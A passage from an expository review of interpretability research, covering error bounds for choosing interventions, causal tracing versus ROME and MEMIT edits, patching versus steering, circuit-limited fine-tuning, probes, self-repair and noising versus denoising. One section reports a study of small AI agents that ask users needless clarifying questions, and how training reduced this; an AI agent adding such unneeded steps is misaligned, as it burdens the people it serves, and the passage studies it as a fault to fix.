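Let *c* be the candidate with the highest predicted value and *b* any other candidate. The true value of *c* is at least V̂(*c*) − E, and the true value of *b* is at most V̂(*b*) + E. Subtracting one from the other gives:

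V(*c*) − V(*b*) ≥ V̂(*c*) − V̂(*b*) − 2E

The explanation's *margin* is its predicted lead for *c* over the second-best candidate. If the margin is greater than 2E, the right-hand side is positive for every *b*, so *c* is the best choice. If the margin is smaller, *c* may be wrong, but V̂(*c*) is still at least as high as V̂(*b*) for every *b*, so the regret (how much better the best candidate is than *c*) is at most 2E.

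In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) proved the same kind of bound for causal abstractions. In the detailed model, the simple model's best choice is at most 2(*e* + *s*) worse than the best available action. If one action in the simple model stands for several detailed ones, the bound holds for each of them.

They used the result to build a shortlist. If every prediction is within E, the best candidate's prediction can't be more than 2E below the top one, so they could discard everything below that line and test the rest on the detailed model. Dyer and colleagues tried this on a simulated epidemic, choosing which of ten communities of 100 people to lock down. The simple model had four communities of 50 people and advanced in longer time steps. Starting with the simple model gave lower regret than using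 only the detailed one, provided the cutoff was strict enough. A strict cutoff was fairly safe here because the simple model's top choice corresponded to the best community in the detailed one. Where that isn't true, a cutoff stricter than 2E could discard the best option.

Finding E is the main difficulty. Dyer and colleagues point out that their guarantees require a known error bound that holds for every intervention. They suggest that a domain expert may supply one, but say this is unreasonable to expect when the models are hard-to-interpret black boxes. Large neural networks are models of this kind.

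The condition can be made less strict, because an error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change their order. Let the *spread* be the difference between the largest and smallest values of V̂(*a*) − V(*a*), counting underestimates as negative. The argument above still works with the spread in place of 2E:

if margin > spread, the explanation's choice is right

otherwise, regret ≤ spread − margin

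The spread is never more than 2E and can be much less. If an explanation overestimates every candidate by 10, E is 10 but the spread is 0, so the explanation still leads to the same intervention.

In the loan example, measured in percentages, the explanation predicts a cost of 20% for the deposit and 33.3% for the raise, so the margin is 13.3 points. It is right about the deposit but overestimates the cost of the raise by 20 points, so the spread is 20 points. Because the margin is smaller than the spread, the right choice is not guaranteed, and the regret can be at most 20 − 13.3, or 6.7 points, which is exactly what the applicant loses. In dollars, the margin is $20,000 and the spread is $15,000, the amount by which the explanation overestimates the cost of the raise, so the choice is guaranteed to be right. The simpler condition would not have shown this, because 2E is $30,000, which is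 more than the margin.

### Two circuits with a missing part

A small made-up circuit shows how an explanation can predict every normal output and fail the margin condition. A component U switches on A, and the output is 3 when A is on. A second component, B, is normally off, but it takes over if U is on and A is silent. The output is also 3 when B is on. In symbols:

A = U

B = U and not A

output = 3 if A or B is on, otherwise 0

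An engineer wants to lower the output from 3. Switching off U carries a penalty of 1, perhaps because other useful behaviour depends on it, and switching off A carries no penalty. Her explanation is that U drives A, and A drives the output. In ordinary operation B never comes on, so this explanation is right about every output.

| Change | Predicted output | Actual output | Cost | Predicted net gain | Actual net gain |
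|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off U | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Switch off A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

She switches off A, expecting a net gain of 3, and gains nothing. Switching off U would have given her 2. The explanation's margin is 1. Its error is 0 for U and 3 for A, so the spread is 3, and her regret of 2 is the largest possible with this margin and spread. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small compensate in a similar way, though less exactly.

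Now replace B with another component, C, which U also switches on and which adds 0.3 to the output whenever it is on. The normal output is 3.3, but the explanation still predicts 3, so its output fidelity is worse than before. Switching off A leaves an output of 0.3, a gain of 3. Switching off U brings the output to 0, a gain of 3.3, or 2.3 after the cost. The explanation predicts net gains of 3 for A and 2 for U, so the engineer correctly chooses A. The spread is 0.3, well below the margin of 1.

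Ranking the two explanations by how well they predict normal outputs would therefore put them in the wrong order, because B reverses the choice even though it never affects a normal output, while C affects the output whenever U is on without changing the choice.

Even a partial backup can reverse the choice. Suppose B restores a share *r* of the lost output. Switching off A then gains 3(1 − *r*), and switching off U still gains 2. U becomes the better choice once *r* exceeds one third. If B restores less than that, the engineer can ignore B.

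The margin condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an explanation that fails it may still lead to the right intervention by luck. If switching off A carried a penalty of 2 instead of none, the explanation would predict a net gain of 1 for A and 2 for U. The engineer would correctly choose U, even though the spread is still 3 and the margin still 1.

### Why a low average error is not enough

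The conditions above depend on the worst errors among the candidates, but researchers usually report average errors. Suppose an engineer has 100 candidate interventions, and an explanation predicts 99 of them perfectly. The best of these is worth 5. The last candidate is worth −4, but the explanation predicts 6. The average error is only 0.1, yet she will choose the last candidate because the error makes it look best, and her regret will be 9.

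Searching for the highest predicted value favours candidates that the explanation overrates. The more candidates she considers, the more chances there are for a large error to put the wrong one on top. An average error guarantees only that the regret is no more than that average multiplied by the number of candidates, here 10. When the candidates include combinations of components, there are too many for this limit to be useful.

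Interchange intervention accuracy is also an average. In the circuit with the backup, suppose a researcher tests every swap of U or A between runs with U on and runs with U off, including swaps between identical runs. The explanation is right about seven of the eight swaps, a score of 87.5%. It is wrong about putting A's "off" value into a run where U is on, which is what the engineer plans to do. The score also counts every mismatch equally, whether the output is slightly or disastrously wrong.

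Some researchers use the largest error instead. Geiger and colleagues note that Beckers and others proposed this for approximate abstractions in 2019. Geiger's group lets the user choose how to combine the errors and which interventions to count. Their example of an average uses a model that adds whole numbers and a simplification that first rounds each number down to a multiple of ten. The average error is 4.5, but the simplified sum is correct 55% of the time and off by 10 the rest, when the last digits add up to ten or more.

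*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the inputs into those where an explanation predicts the results of swaps well and those where it does not, then looking for what distinguishes the two groups. This is more useful than a single score for someone who knows which inputs matter. For example, an engineer concerned only with medical questions could check whether most of them fall into the well-predicted group.

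Errors can be averaged over prompts when the goal is an average over the same prompts. If an engineer wants to reduce the average rate of harmful answers, errors on individual prompts matter only as much as they change that average. She can calculate the average error for each intervention and use the largest as E. Averaging over interventions too would hide a large error on any one of them.

If she cannot test every candidate, she has to estimate the largest error from a sample, which can easily miss it. Testing 20 of the 100 candidates at random would miss the bad one 80% of the time. Testing the explanation's first choice would catch the error right away, but only if the explanation overrates that choice. In the loan example, the deposit works exactly as predicted, and the error is in the prediction for the raise, which the applicant has no reason to try.

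## Does finding where a behaviour sits tell you where to change it?

*Localization* means finding the components of a network that carry or produce a behaviour. People often use it to decide where to intervene, assuming that the best place to change a behaviour is where they found it. Researchers have tested this assumption by intervening at many places in a network and comparing the results with the localization. The localized place was sometimes the best one to change, but in several studies it was no better than other places, and in a few cases it was worse.

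### Causal tracing, ROME and MEMIT

The debate began with simple facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing* in 2022 to find where a language model holds a fact like this. It is a form of denoising in which the researcher corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". She usually restores a few neighbouring layers at one position and measures how much of the right answer comes back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, write this as a fraction, where p is the probability of the true answer:

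tracing effect = [p(restored) − p(noised)] / [p(clean) − p(noised)]

In one example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect of those layers would be 0.54.

Averaged over many facts, the effects were largest in the MLPs of fairly early layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng's group built two editing methods around this result. ROME treats the output weights of an MLP, W, as a memory. The activation for the subject's last token, k, works as a key, and multiplying it by W retrieves a vector v that carries the fact:

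Wk = v

To change the fact, the researcher searches for a vector v\* that would make the model give the new answer. She then adds a correction Δ to the weights so that the old key retrieves the new vector:

(W + Δ)k ≈ v\*

ROME makes this correction in a single layer. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the default is layer 6 of 28. MEMIT spreads the correction over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

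### Comparing the trace with the edit, fact by fact

Meng's group had checked their choice by comparing the average tracing effect at each layer with the average success of edits there. Hase and colleagues asked whether the two also matched for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME and MEMIT work well in layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts traced to other layers, for example 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

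They then used ROME to replace each true answer with a false one, repeating the edit at nine different layers. Their main measure was the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

rewrite score = [p(new answer after edit) − p(new answer before)] / [1 − p(new answer before)]

The correlation between the strength of a fact's trace at layer 6 and the success of edits there was slightly negative, at −0.13, although people had assumed that edits would work best where the trace was strong. In most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite score each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7% by itself and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the trace added almost nothing to knowing which layer ROME had edited.

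These figures need some care, because ROME worked at nearly every layer tested. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Choosing a layer by tracing would also usually lower the score only slightly. For example, editing at layer 17 because the trace pointed there would lose about three points on average compared with editing at layer 6.

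Hase and colleagues repeated the regressions with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning (further training of the weights), on several editing tasks. The choice of layer explained less of the variation in these tests, 58.5% on average, but adding the tracing effect still contributed little, at most 3.2 percentage points. Some of the remaining variation may come from facts that are hard to edit at any layer, which no method of choosing layers could explain. The result also held with a second dataset, a second model, a different localization method, and measures of whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and left facts about similar subjects unchanged.

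### Making the edit more like the trace

Inserting a false fact may have been the wrong task, so Hase and colleagues designed four others, each closer to causal tracing in some respect. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model should complete with "Spain".

- Tracing Reversal trains the model to give whatever answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
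- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification raises it further.
- Fact Forcing adds noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and trains the model to answer "Spain" anyway.

Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing or amplifying a fact than for inserting a false one, even though erasure seems the most likely to depend on location, since removing something should require knowing where it is. It made little difference whether the edit covered one layer or the five layers that the trace had restored. Restricting the analysis to facts with a trace concentrated in a few layers also changed almost nothing.

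Tracing was partly successful only for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where the tracing effect explained an additional 3% of the variation, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. The relationship was positive and statistically significant. Hase and colleagues compared the tasks and concluded that the noisy input was responsible. The task has little practical use, because it involves making a model name the right country when noise obscures the university's name. Even for this task, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose one.

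Their experiments used short English prompts and models of at most six billion parameters. They also edited whole MLP layers, so the results don't rule out a better match for smaller components or other kinds of behaviour.

### The right place and the wrong edit

Causal tracing works better as a guide to a general region. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested it on two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and two ordinary language models of similar size. Unlike GPT-J, a masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides. In all four models, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, although the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

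Park and Jo then applied MEMIT to 500 facts at a time, varying the token position and the layers they edited. In both diffusion models, edits worked best at the last token of the subject, as the trace suggested, and much worse at positions after the subject. The best range of layers overlapped with the traced range but did not match it, so they chose the layers for each model by trying edits and measuring the results.

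Localization helped identify where to edit the model, but not what change to make there. Even in a good location, the edits often failed when the new answer was longer than one token. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", the first version of the edit trained the model to predict both words from two blanks. In practice, a diffusion model may fill in one word first and then predict the other from the half-finished answer, which this version did not account for. Including half-finished answers when computing the edit restored much of the lost performance. The standard benchmark of facts would not have revealed this problem, because about 98% of its answers are a single token for LLaDA.

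### Patching and steering favour different layers

Hase and colleagues compared changing activations with changing weights. Two methods that both change activations can also disagree about the best layer. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied models that give outdated answers, such as naming a company's former chief executive, even though they can name the current one when the question includes a date. The researchers first used patching to locate the preference for the old answer. They copied the activation at the last token of a prompt with a date into a run without the date, and recorded how often the model switched to the newer answer.

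They also built a steering vector from the average difference between the two kinds of run, measured at the layer where patching worked best. They added it at that layer, or at layer 2 or 3, where patching did almost nothing. The table shows how often the model switched to the newer answer.

| Model | Patching, best layer | Patching, early layer | Steering, best patching layer | Steering, early layer |
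|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 72% | 9% | 47% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 5% | 54% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 1% | 32% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 3% | 36% | 36% |

An engineer who used the patching results to decide where to steer would have chosen the wrong layer in three of the four models, with steering success about 13 percentage points lower than at the best layer. Across all the layers tested, the rank correlation between patching and steering success was −0.67 and −0.82 in the two Qwen models, −0.98 in Mistral and 0 in Llama. A correlation of −1 would mean the two methods ranked the layers in exactly opposite orders.

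The steering tests used only 32 to 87 questions per model, and the early layer's advantage was statistically significant only in Mistral. Hossain and colleagues also report that the best patching layer was the most selective, so an engineer who cares a lot about not changing other answers might still prefer it.

A much simpler intervention worked better than both kinds of steering. When the researchers put a short date in front of the question, the models gave the newer answer in 61% to 81% of cases, compared with 29% to 62% for steering at the best patching layer on the same questions. The comparison favours the prompt, because the researchers had selected questions on which a similar dated prompt already worked. Still, someone who considers only which layer to change will miss interventions from outside the model, even when they work better.

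### Training only the localized part

Fine-tuning usually changes every weight. To avoid damaging other abilities, some researchers first find the circuit for the behaviour they want to change and then train only the components in it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* that this can fail because the circuit moves during training. Suppose a model performs a task with components B1 and B2, but ordinary fine-tuning would shift the task to A1 and A2. A researcher who finds the circuit before training will train B1 and B2 and freeze A1 and A2.

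Chen and colleagues tracked circuits in two models of seven and eight billion parameters throughout fine-tuning. The circuits changed substantially, even for choosing gendered pronouns, a task the model already performed with over 85% accuracy. Connections involving attention heads changed more than those involving MLPs.

They then compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on general science questions: training every component, training the 800 components in the original circuit, and training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP components. Training the circuit worked better than training everything, but not substantially better than training the random set. Without the random set, the benefit of changing fewer weights would have looked like a benefit of localization.

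The circuit did somewhat better when the aim was to make a model forget biological facts. With training limited to the circuit, the model got 73.6% of the biology questions wrong, compared with 71.6% for random components and 68.5% for full training. It correctly answered 45.7% of the questions it was supposed to keep answering, compared with 44.1% for random components and 46.7% for full training. On a pattern-copying task that depends mainly on attention heads, the circuit beat the random set by less than one point on both measures.

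Chen and colleagues conclude that localization looks effective in published work because most of that work concerns factual knowledge, which sits mainly in MLPs and moves less. A gain of about two points on one set of facts is modest support for this. The explanation also doesn't account for why Hase and colleagues, who edited facts in MLPs, still found the trace almost useless for choosing a layer.

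*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) reports a similar comparison on small AI agents that ask too many questions. In the test environment, a user might write "Ship the Sam draft now" when the workspace contains only one draft for Sam, and the agent would ask which draft the user meant. The researchers located a band of layers that controlled the decision to ask or act. They then trained each model on corrected examples in two ways, once in that band only and once in all layers. To pass, a model had to at least halve both the number of interventions it needed from a simulated supervisor and the supervisor's total workload, keep nearly all its questions about ambiguous requests, and retain its general abilities.

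| Model | Passes when trained in the localized band | Passes when trained in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Localization clearly helped on Qwen. Training all layers reduced unnecessary questions about as much as training only the localized layers, but it also removed 11 to 14 of roughly 100 useful questions, and the model began asking again about things the user had already answered. On Gemma, the localized version stopped asking questions altogether, even when the request was ambiguous.

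Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which models would benefit from localized training. Their first rule used the overlap between the direction that controls asking and a direction for the general style of the reply. Qwen had little overlap and gemma had a lot, so the rule predicted that localized training would work on OLMo-3, which had even less overlap than Qwen. Localized training failed on OLMo-3, while training all layers succeeded. Their second rule predicted trouble when the controlling layers were near the middle of the network. The two rules made opposite predictions for Phi-4, and the first run contradicted both. They had agreed in advance to stop if their rules failed, so they did not fit a third.

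### Accurate knowledge inside, wrong answers outside

People also locate information with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, and 144 of the cases involved a hazard that needed attention. The model's written answers flagged 65 of those 144, or 45%. A probe on layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

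If the model already had this information, it seemed possible to make its answers reflect it. Basu and colleagues took the average difference in layer 23 activations between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed, and added it as a steering vector. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards (24%) and disrupted 4 of the 65 correct detections (6%), the best result of the four approaches they tried. At a lower strength, the vector corrected five cases and disrupted five, about the same as a random direction.

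Another approach used Steerling-8B, a model built to compute through thousands of named medical concepts. Changing the concepts most relevant to each hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed cases and disrupted 25 of 47 correct ones. Changing random concepts instead corrected 26 and disrupted 29. The named concepts were easy to read, but they contributed so little to the model's computation that changing the relevant ones had no special effect.

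The gap between what the probe detected inside the model and what the model wrote is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers searched the answers for keywords to detect mentions of hazards, and a better search raised the model's measured rate from 45% to 73%. The paper's 53-point gap is also the difference between an AUROC and a detection rate, which measure different things. The data may have inflated the probe's score as well. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only which cases physicians had written would reach an AUROC of about 83%.

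Zavattari and colleagues have stronger evidence that a model can hold information without using it. In four of their five models, a probe showed the agent represented a request as clear even while asking about it. In the two models where they pushed this representation further towards "clear", at most one of more than 70 unnecessary questions disappeared. An engineer who tried to improve the agent's recognition of ambiguity would be fixing a part that already worked.

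### Why the best place can be somewhere else

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact and only some happen to do so. An edit to another layer can then override the layers that do. Suppose layers 16 to 20 add 4 to the logit for "Rome", and an edit at layer 6 adds 10 to the logit for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layers 16 to 20 have not been edited. Tracing measures the 4 points those layers normally add, but the edit's success depends on how large a change it can make at layer 6 and how much of that change reaches the output. The same applies to erasing a fact, because an edit at another layer can cancel the 4 points for "Rome" without removing their source.

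The residual stream may also explain the results on outdated answers. At layer 2, the last position in the prompt probably contains little information about the date, so copying its activation changes almost nothing. A steering vector adds information of its own, and because each layer adds to the stream, a vector added at layer 2 can still be present at layer 23, where the model uses it. Hossain and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that a fixed vector worked at layers where patching had no effect.

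Later layers may also amplify an early edit, be unaffected by it, or compensate for it, as the backup name movers do. Zavattari and colleagues speculated that an edit in the middle of a network leaves more layers to undo it, but their second rule, which was based on this idea, failed on Phi-4.

Their experiments on gemma also suggest that teaching a model when to change its decisions can involve more layers than changing a single decision. A push at one layer was enough to change most individual decisions, but training only three of gemma's 26 layers was not enough for it to learn the corrections. Training 8 to 12 layers was enough, but the model learned never to ask. It took 18 layers for the model to learn to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones. A test of single decisions would therefore not have revealed how much of the network the training needed.

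### The case for acting on localization

Localization has helped researchers choose where to intervene, including in some of the studies that criticise it. Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. Chen and colleagues found that training a larger circuit could work better than training random components. They also ran ordinary fine-tuning, located the circuit in the finished model, and used it to choose which components to train in a new run from the start. This gave substantially better results on arithmetic. The method is impractical because it requires doing the full training first, but it suggests that localization can guide training if researchers can predict where the circuit will end up.

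The clearest success came when researchers localized a behaviour with the same intervention they planned to use. To find where to steer their agents, Zavattari and colleagues shifted activations at different layers on training examples and kept the layer where the shift most often made the agent act instead of asking an unnecessary question. In a single test on new examples, shifting activations at that layer changed 72% to 100% of decisions, depending on the model. On Qwen, the shift changed 97% of decisions at layer 28, 23% at layer 24 and none at layers 12 and 20. They compared these shifts with shifts in random directions only at a milder strength. At that strength, their shifts changed 12% to 20% of decisions in four models and 75% in Phi-4, and the random ones changed none.

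They also used the result to steer Qwen, but only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and another that the model was about to ask a question. In three runs of 200 tasks, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, and the model kept nearly all its useful questions. A prompt telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions made the supervisor intervene more often. For outdated answers, however, prompting had worked better than steering, so neither is a safe default.

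A researcher who tries the planned intervention at each layer measures its value on a sample. In terms of the margin condition, the main remaining error is the difference between that sample and the cases she cares about. If she localizes by patching and then edits weights, she also has to assume that the two interventions rank the layers in the same order. Fact Forcing shows that a partial resemblance between them is not enough. It used the same noisy input and target answer as causal tracing, but the tracing results still explained only about 3% of the variation in edit success.

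Basu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They suggest that steering activations may have fundamental limits as a way to correct errors, and that regulators should not assume that people can correct a model just because they can interpret it. Their evidence covers two models and one task, which is too little to establish a general limit. Their recommendation that regulators ask for proof of effective correction doesn't depend on such a limit, and supporters of interpretability can accept it too. In a 2026 position paper, Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by whether its findings support validated decisions outside the field. Zavattari and colleagues cite this paper and apply its standard by counting how often a supervisor still had to step in, instead of measuring how accurately a probe could read the model.

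This standard allows for actions other than editing. Basu and colleagues propose using their probe as an alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, which requires an accurate probe but no change to the model's answers. The standard also allows for cases where the model doesn't need to change. Zavattari and colleagues had planned to study agents that repeated a question after the user had answered it, which happened in 45% to 67% of cases across three models. Before looking for the responsible layers, they changed the surrounding software so that the agent could see its own earlier question. The repetition stopped completely in both models they retested.

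## How do backup components and interactions hide the right target?

An engineer who tests one component at a time can miss the best target, even if she localizes a behaviour with the same intervention she plans to use. Another component may take over the role of the one she removes, or a component may matter only in combination with others. Each score measures the effect of a single change to an otherwise intact network, so it can be a very poor predictor of what happens when she changes several components at once or intervenes in another way.

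### Redundant causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to a common definition of a cause: A causes B if B would not have happened without A. Researchers rely on this definition when they ablate a component and check whether the output changes. It gives the wrong answer when an effect has several causes, each enough by itself.

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, and it would still have broken without Billy's, so by this definition neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers. Component B in the earlier circuit with U and A was a preempted cause, like Billy's rock.

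In a network, overdetermination takes the form of an OR gate. A researcher cannot detect it by ablating one component at a time, so she has no obvious place to start. Preemption is easier to find, because ablating the first component usually lowers the output somewhat, since the backup replaces only part of its effect. The researcher can then leave that component ablated and test the others again to find the backup.

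Mueller knew of cases of preemption in language models, but of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. He thought the effects of several causes would usually add up, so each cause would have a measurable effect. But he rejected the argument that researchers can accept missing a few causes, because networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. Ablation would then miss the causes of those kinds of behaviour in particular.

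He also warns that component A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, even though ablating A barely changes the output. For example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. An engineer who follows the arrows in a circuit diagram back from B to find an earlier intervention point therefore has to test that point separately.

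### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found backup behaviour in a language model with seven billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is what its output adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer. Its *ablation effect* is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. They expected the ablation effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

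Later layers were compensating for the ablated ones. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less when an earlier attention layer stopped raising it. These responses were strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

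Self-repair doesn't depend on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Researchers had suspected that backups came from dropout, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. Dropout may still contribute in models that use it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads instead of whole layers, and at general text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost contribution that doesn't show up in the output:

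self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the right token's logit.

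Part of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, ablating it shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and every remaining contribution grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

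Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5, which is −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. They suggest holding S fixed during ablation, or at least avoiding ablation to zero, since that changes the vector's length most. This is good advice for measuring what a head normally contributes, but an engineer who plans to switch the head off permanently should let S change, because it will also change when people use the edited model.

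Individual neurons can account for much of the rest. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of the lost effect of one head. But the responsible neurons vary from token to token. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. An engineer therefore can't rely on switching off one backup neuron to stop the compensation.

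It is unclear why models repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer improves a running guess at the next token, so a later head does a job whenever an earlier one has left it undone. Consistent with this, when they gave the backup name movers in GPT-2 small the stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names. But some heads with basic functions, such as finding earlier repetitions of a pattern, did not seem to have backups.

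They think self-repair is a fairly minor problem for finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they will usually stay in the circuit even if their scores drop a lot. Mistakes are most likely for borderline components. Self-repair is a bigger concern for someone choosing an intervention, because she needs to know which component ranks highest, not just which ones belong in the circuit.

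### What noising and denoising measure

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain these problems with ideas from causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's total effect among the paths that carry it. In these terms, a component's noising effect is its *natural indirect effect* (NIE) and its denoising effect is its *pure indirect effect* (PIE). (Some writers use "natural indirect effect" for the denoising effect instead.) Subtracting one from the other gives the *interaction*:

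INT = NIE − PIE

Noising measures the component's effect when the rest of the network has its clean input, and denoising measures that effect when the rest has its corrupted input. The interaction is the difference between the two effects.

The table gives the three quantities for component A, which works with component B. The output is 3 when both are on and 0 when both are off.

| How A and B combine | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction |
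|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Both are needed (AND) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Each adds 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Transformers make interactions likely because every component has a bypass. The residual stream goes into a head but also continues past it, so a patch changes what the head adds and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. Later layers process the sum. Suppose that in the clean run the head contributes 1 and the bypass 2, that both contribute 0 in the corrupted run, and that a later layer squares the sum. The output is 9 in the clean run, 4 after noising the head, 1 after denoising it and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising changes the output by 5 and denoising changes it by 1, so the interaction is 4. If the later layer doubled the sum instead, both effects would be 2 and there would be no interaction.

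Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B the same difference for the bypass. Then:

|INT| ≤ (size of δ_M) × (size of δ_B) × (greatest curvature of the later computation)

Curvature measures how far the later computation departs from a straight line. It is 2 for squaring, so the interaction in the example is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass is the same for both prompts. It is also zero if the effect of changing both is the sum of the effects of changing each alone, as it is when the later computation is linear.

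### How often the two scores disagree

The bound implies that the scores should agree when the two prompts are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this by scoring every attention head both ways and calculating the rank correlation between the two scores.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name completion, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
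| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name completion, new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name completion, new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

For subject-verb agreement, the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The prompts differ more in the tasks with low correlations. Some of the disagreement may be noise among heads with almost no effect, whose order hardly matters, but the disagreement about important heads in GPT-2 small is too large for noise to explain.

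Choosing similar prompts makes the interactions smaller but can also hide relevant heads. In name completion (indirect object identification), the sentence mentions John twice. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, it still repeats a name, so patching can't reveal the heads that detect repetition. All four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect it, would then rank outside the top 26 under noising. When the corrupted prompt uses three different names, one of these heads, L5H5 (head 5 in layer 5), ranks second.

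The bound also matters for benchmarks. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer, because they then know the right answer in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs from the InterpBench benchmark repository. In 99 of them, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

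Tracr stores each of a program's variables in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation takes only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass are usually additive. Noising and denoising therefore give the same scores on most of these programs. Finding the right components in these programs does not show that a method can find a backup, or a head that matters only in combination, in an ordinary language model. Mueller recommended building small models with overdetermination and preemption, and these results suggest that existing compiled models are a poor substitute.

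### Name completion in GPT-2 small

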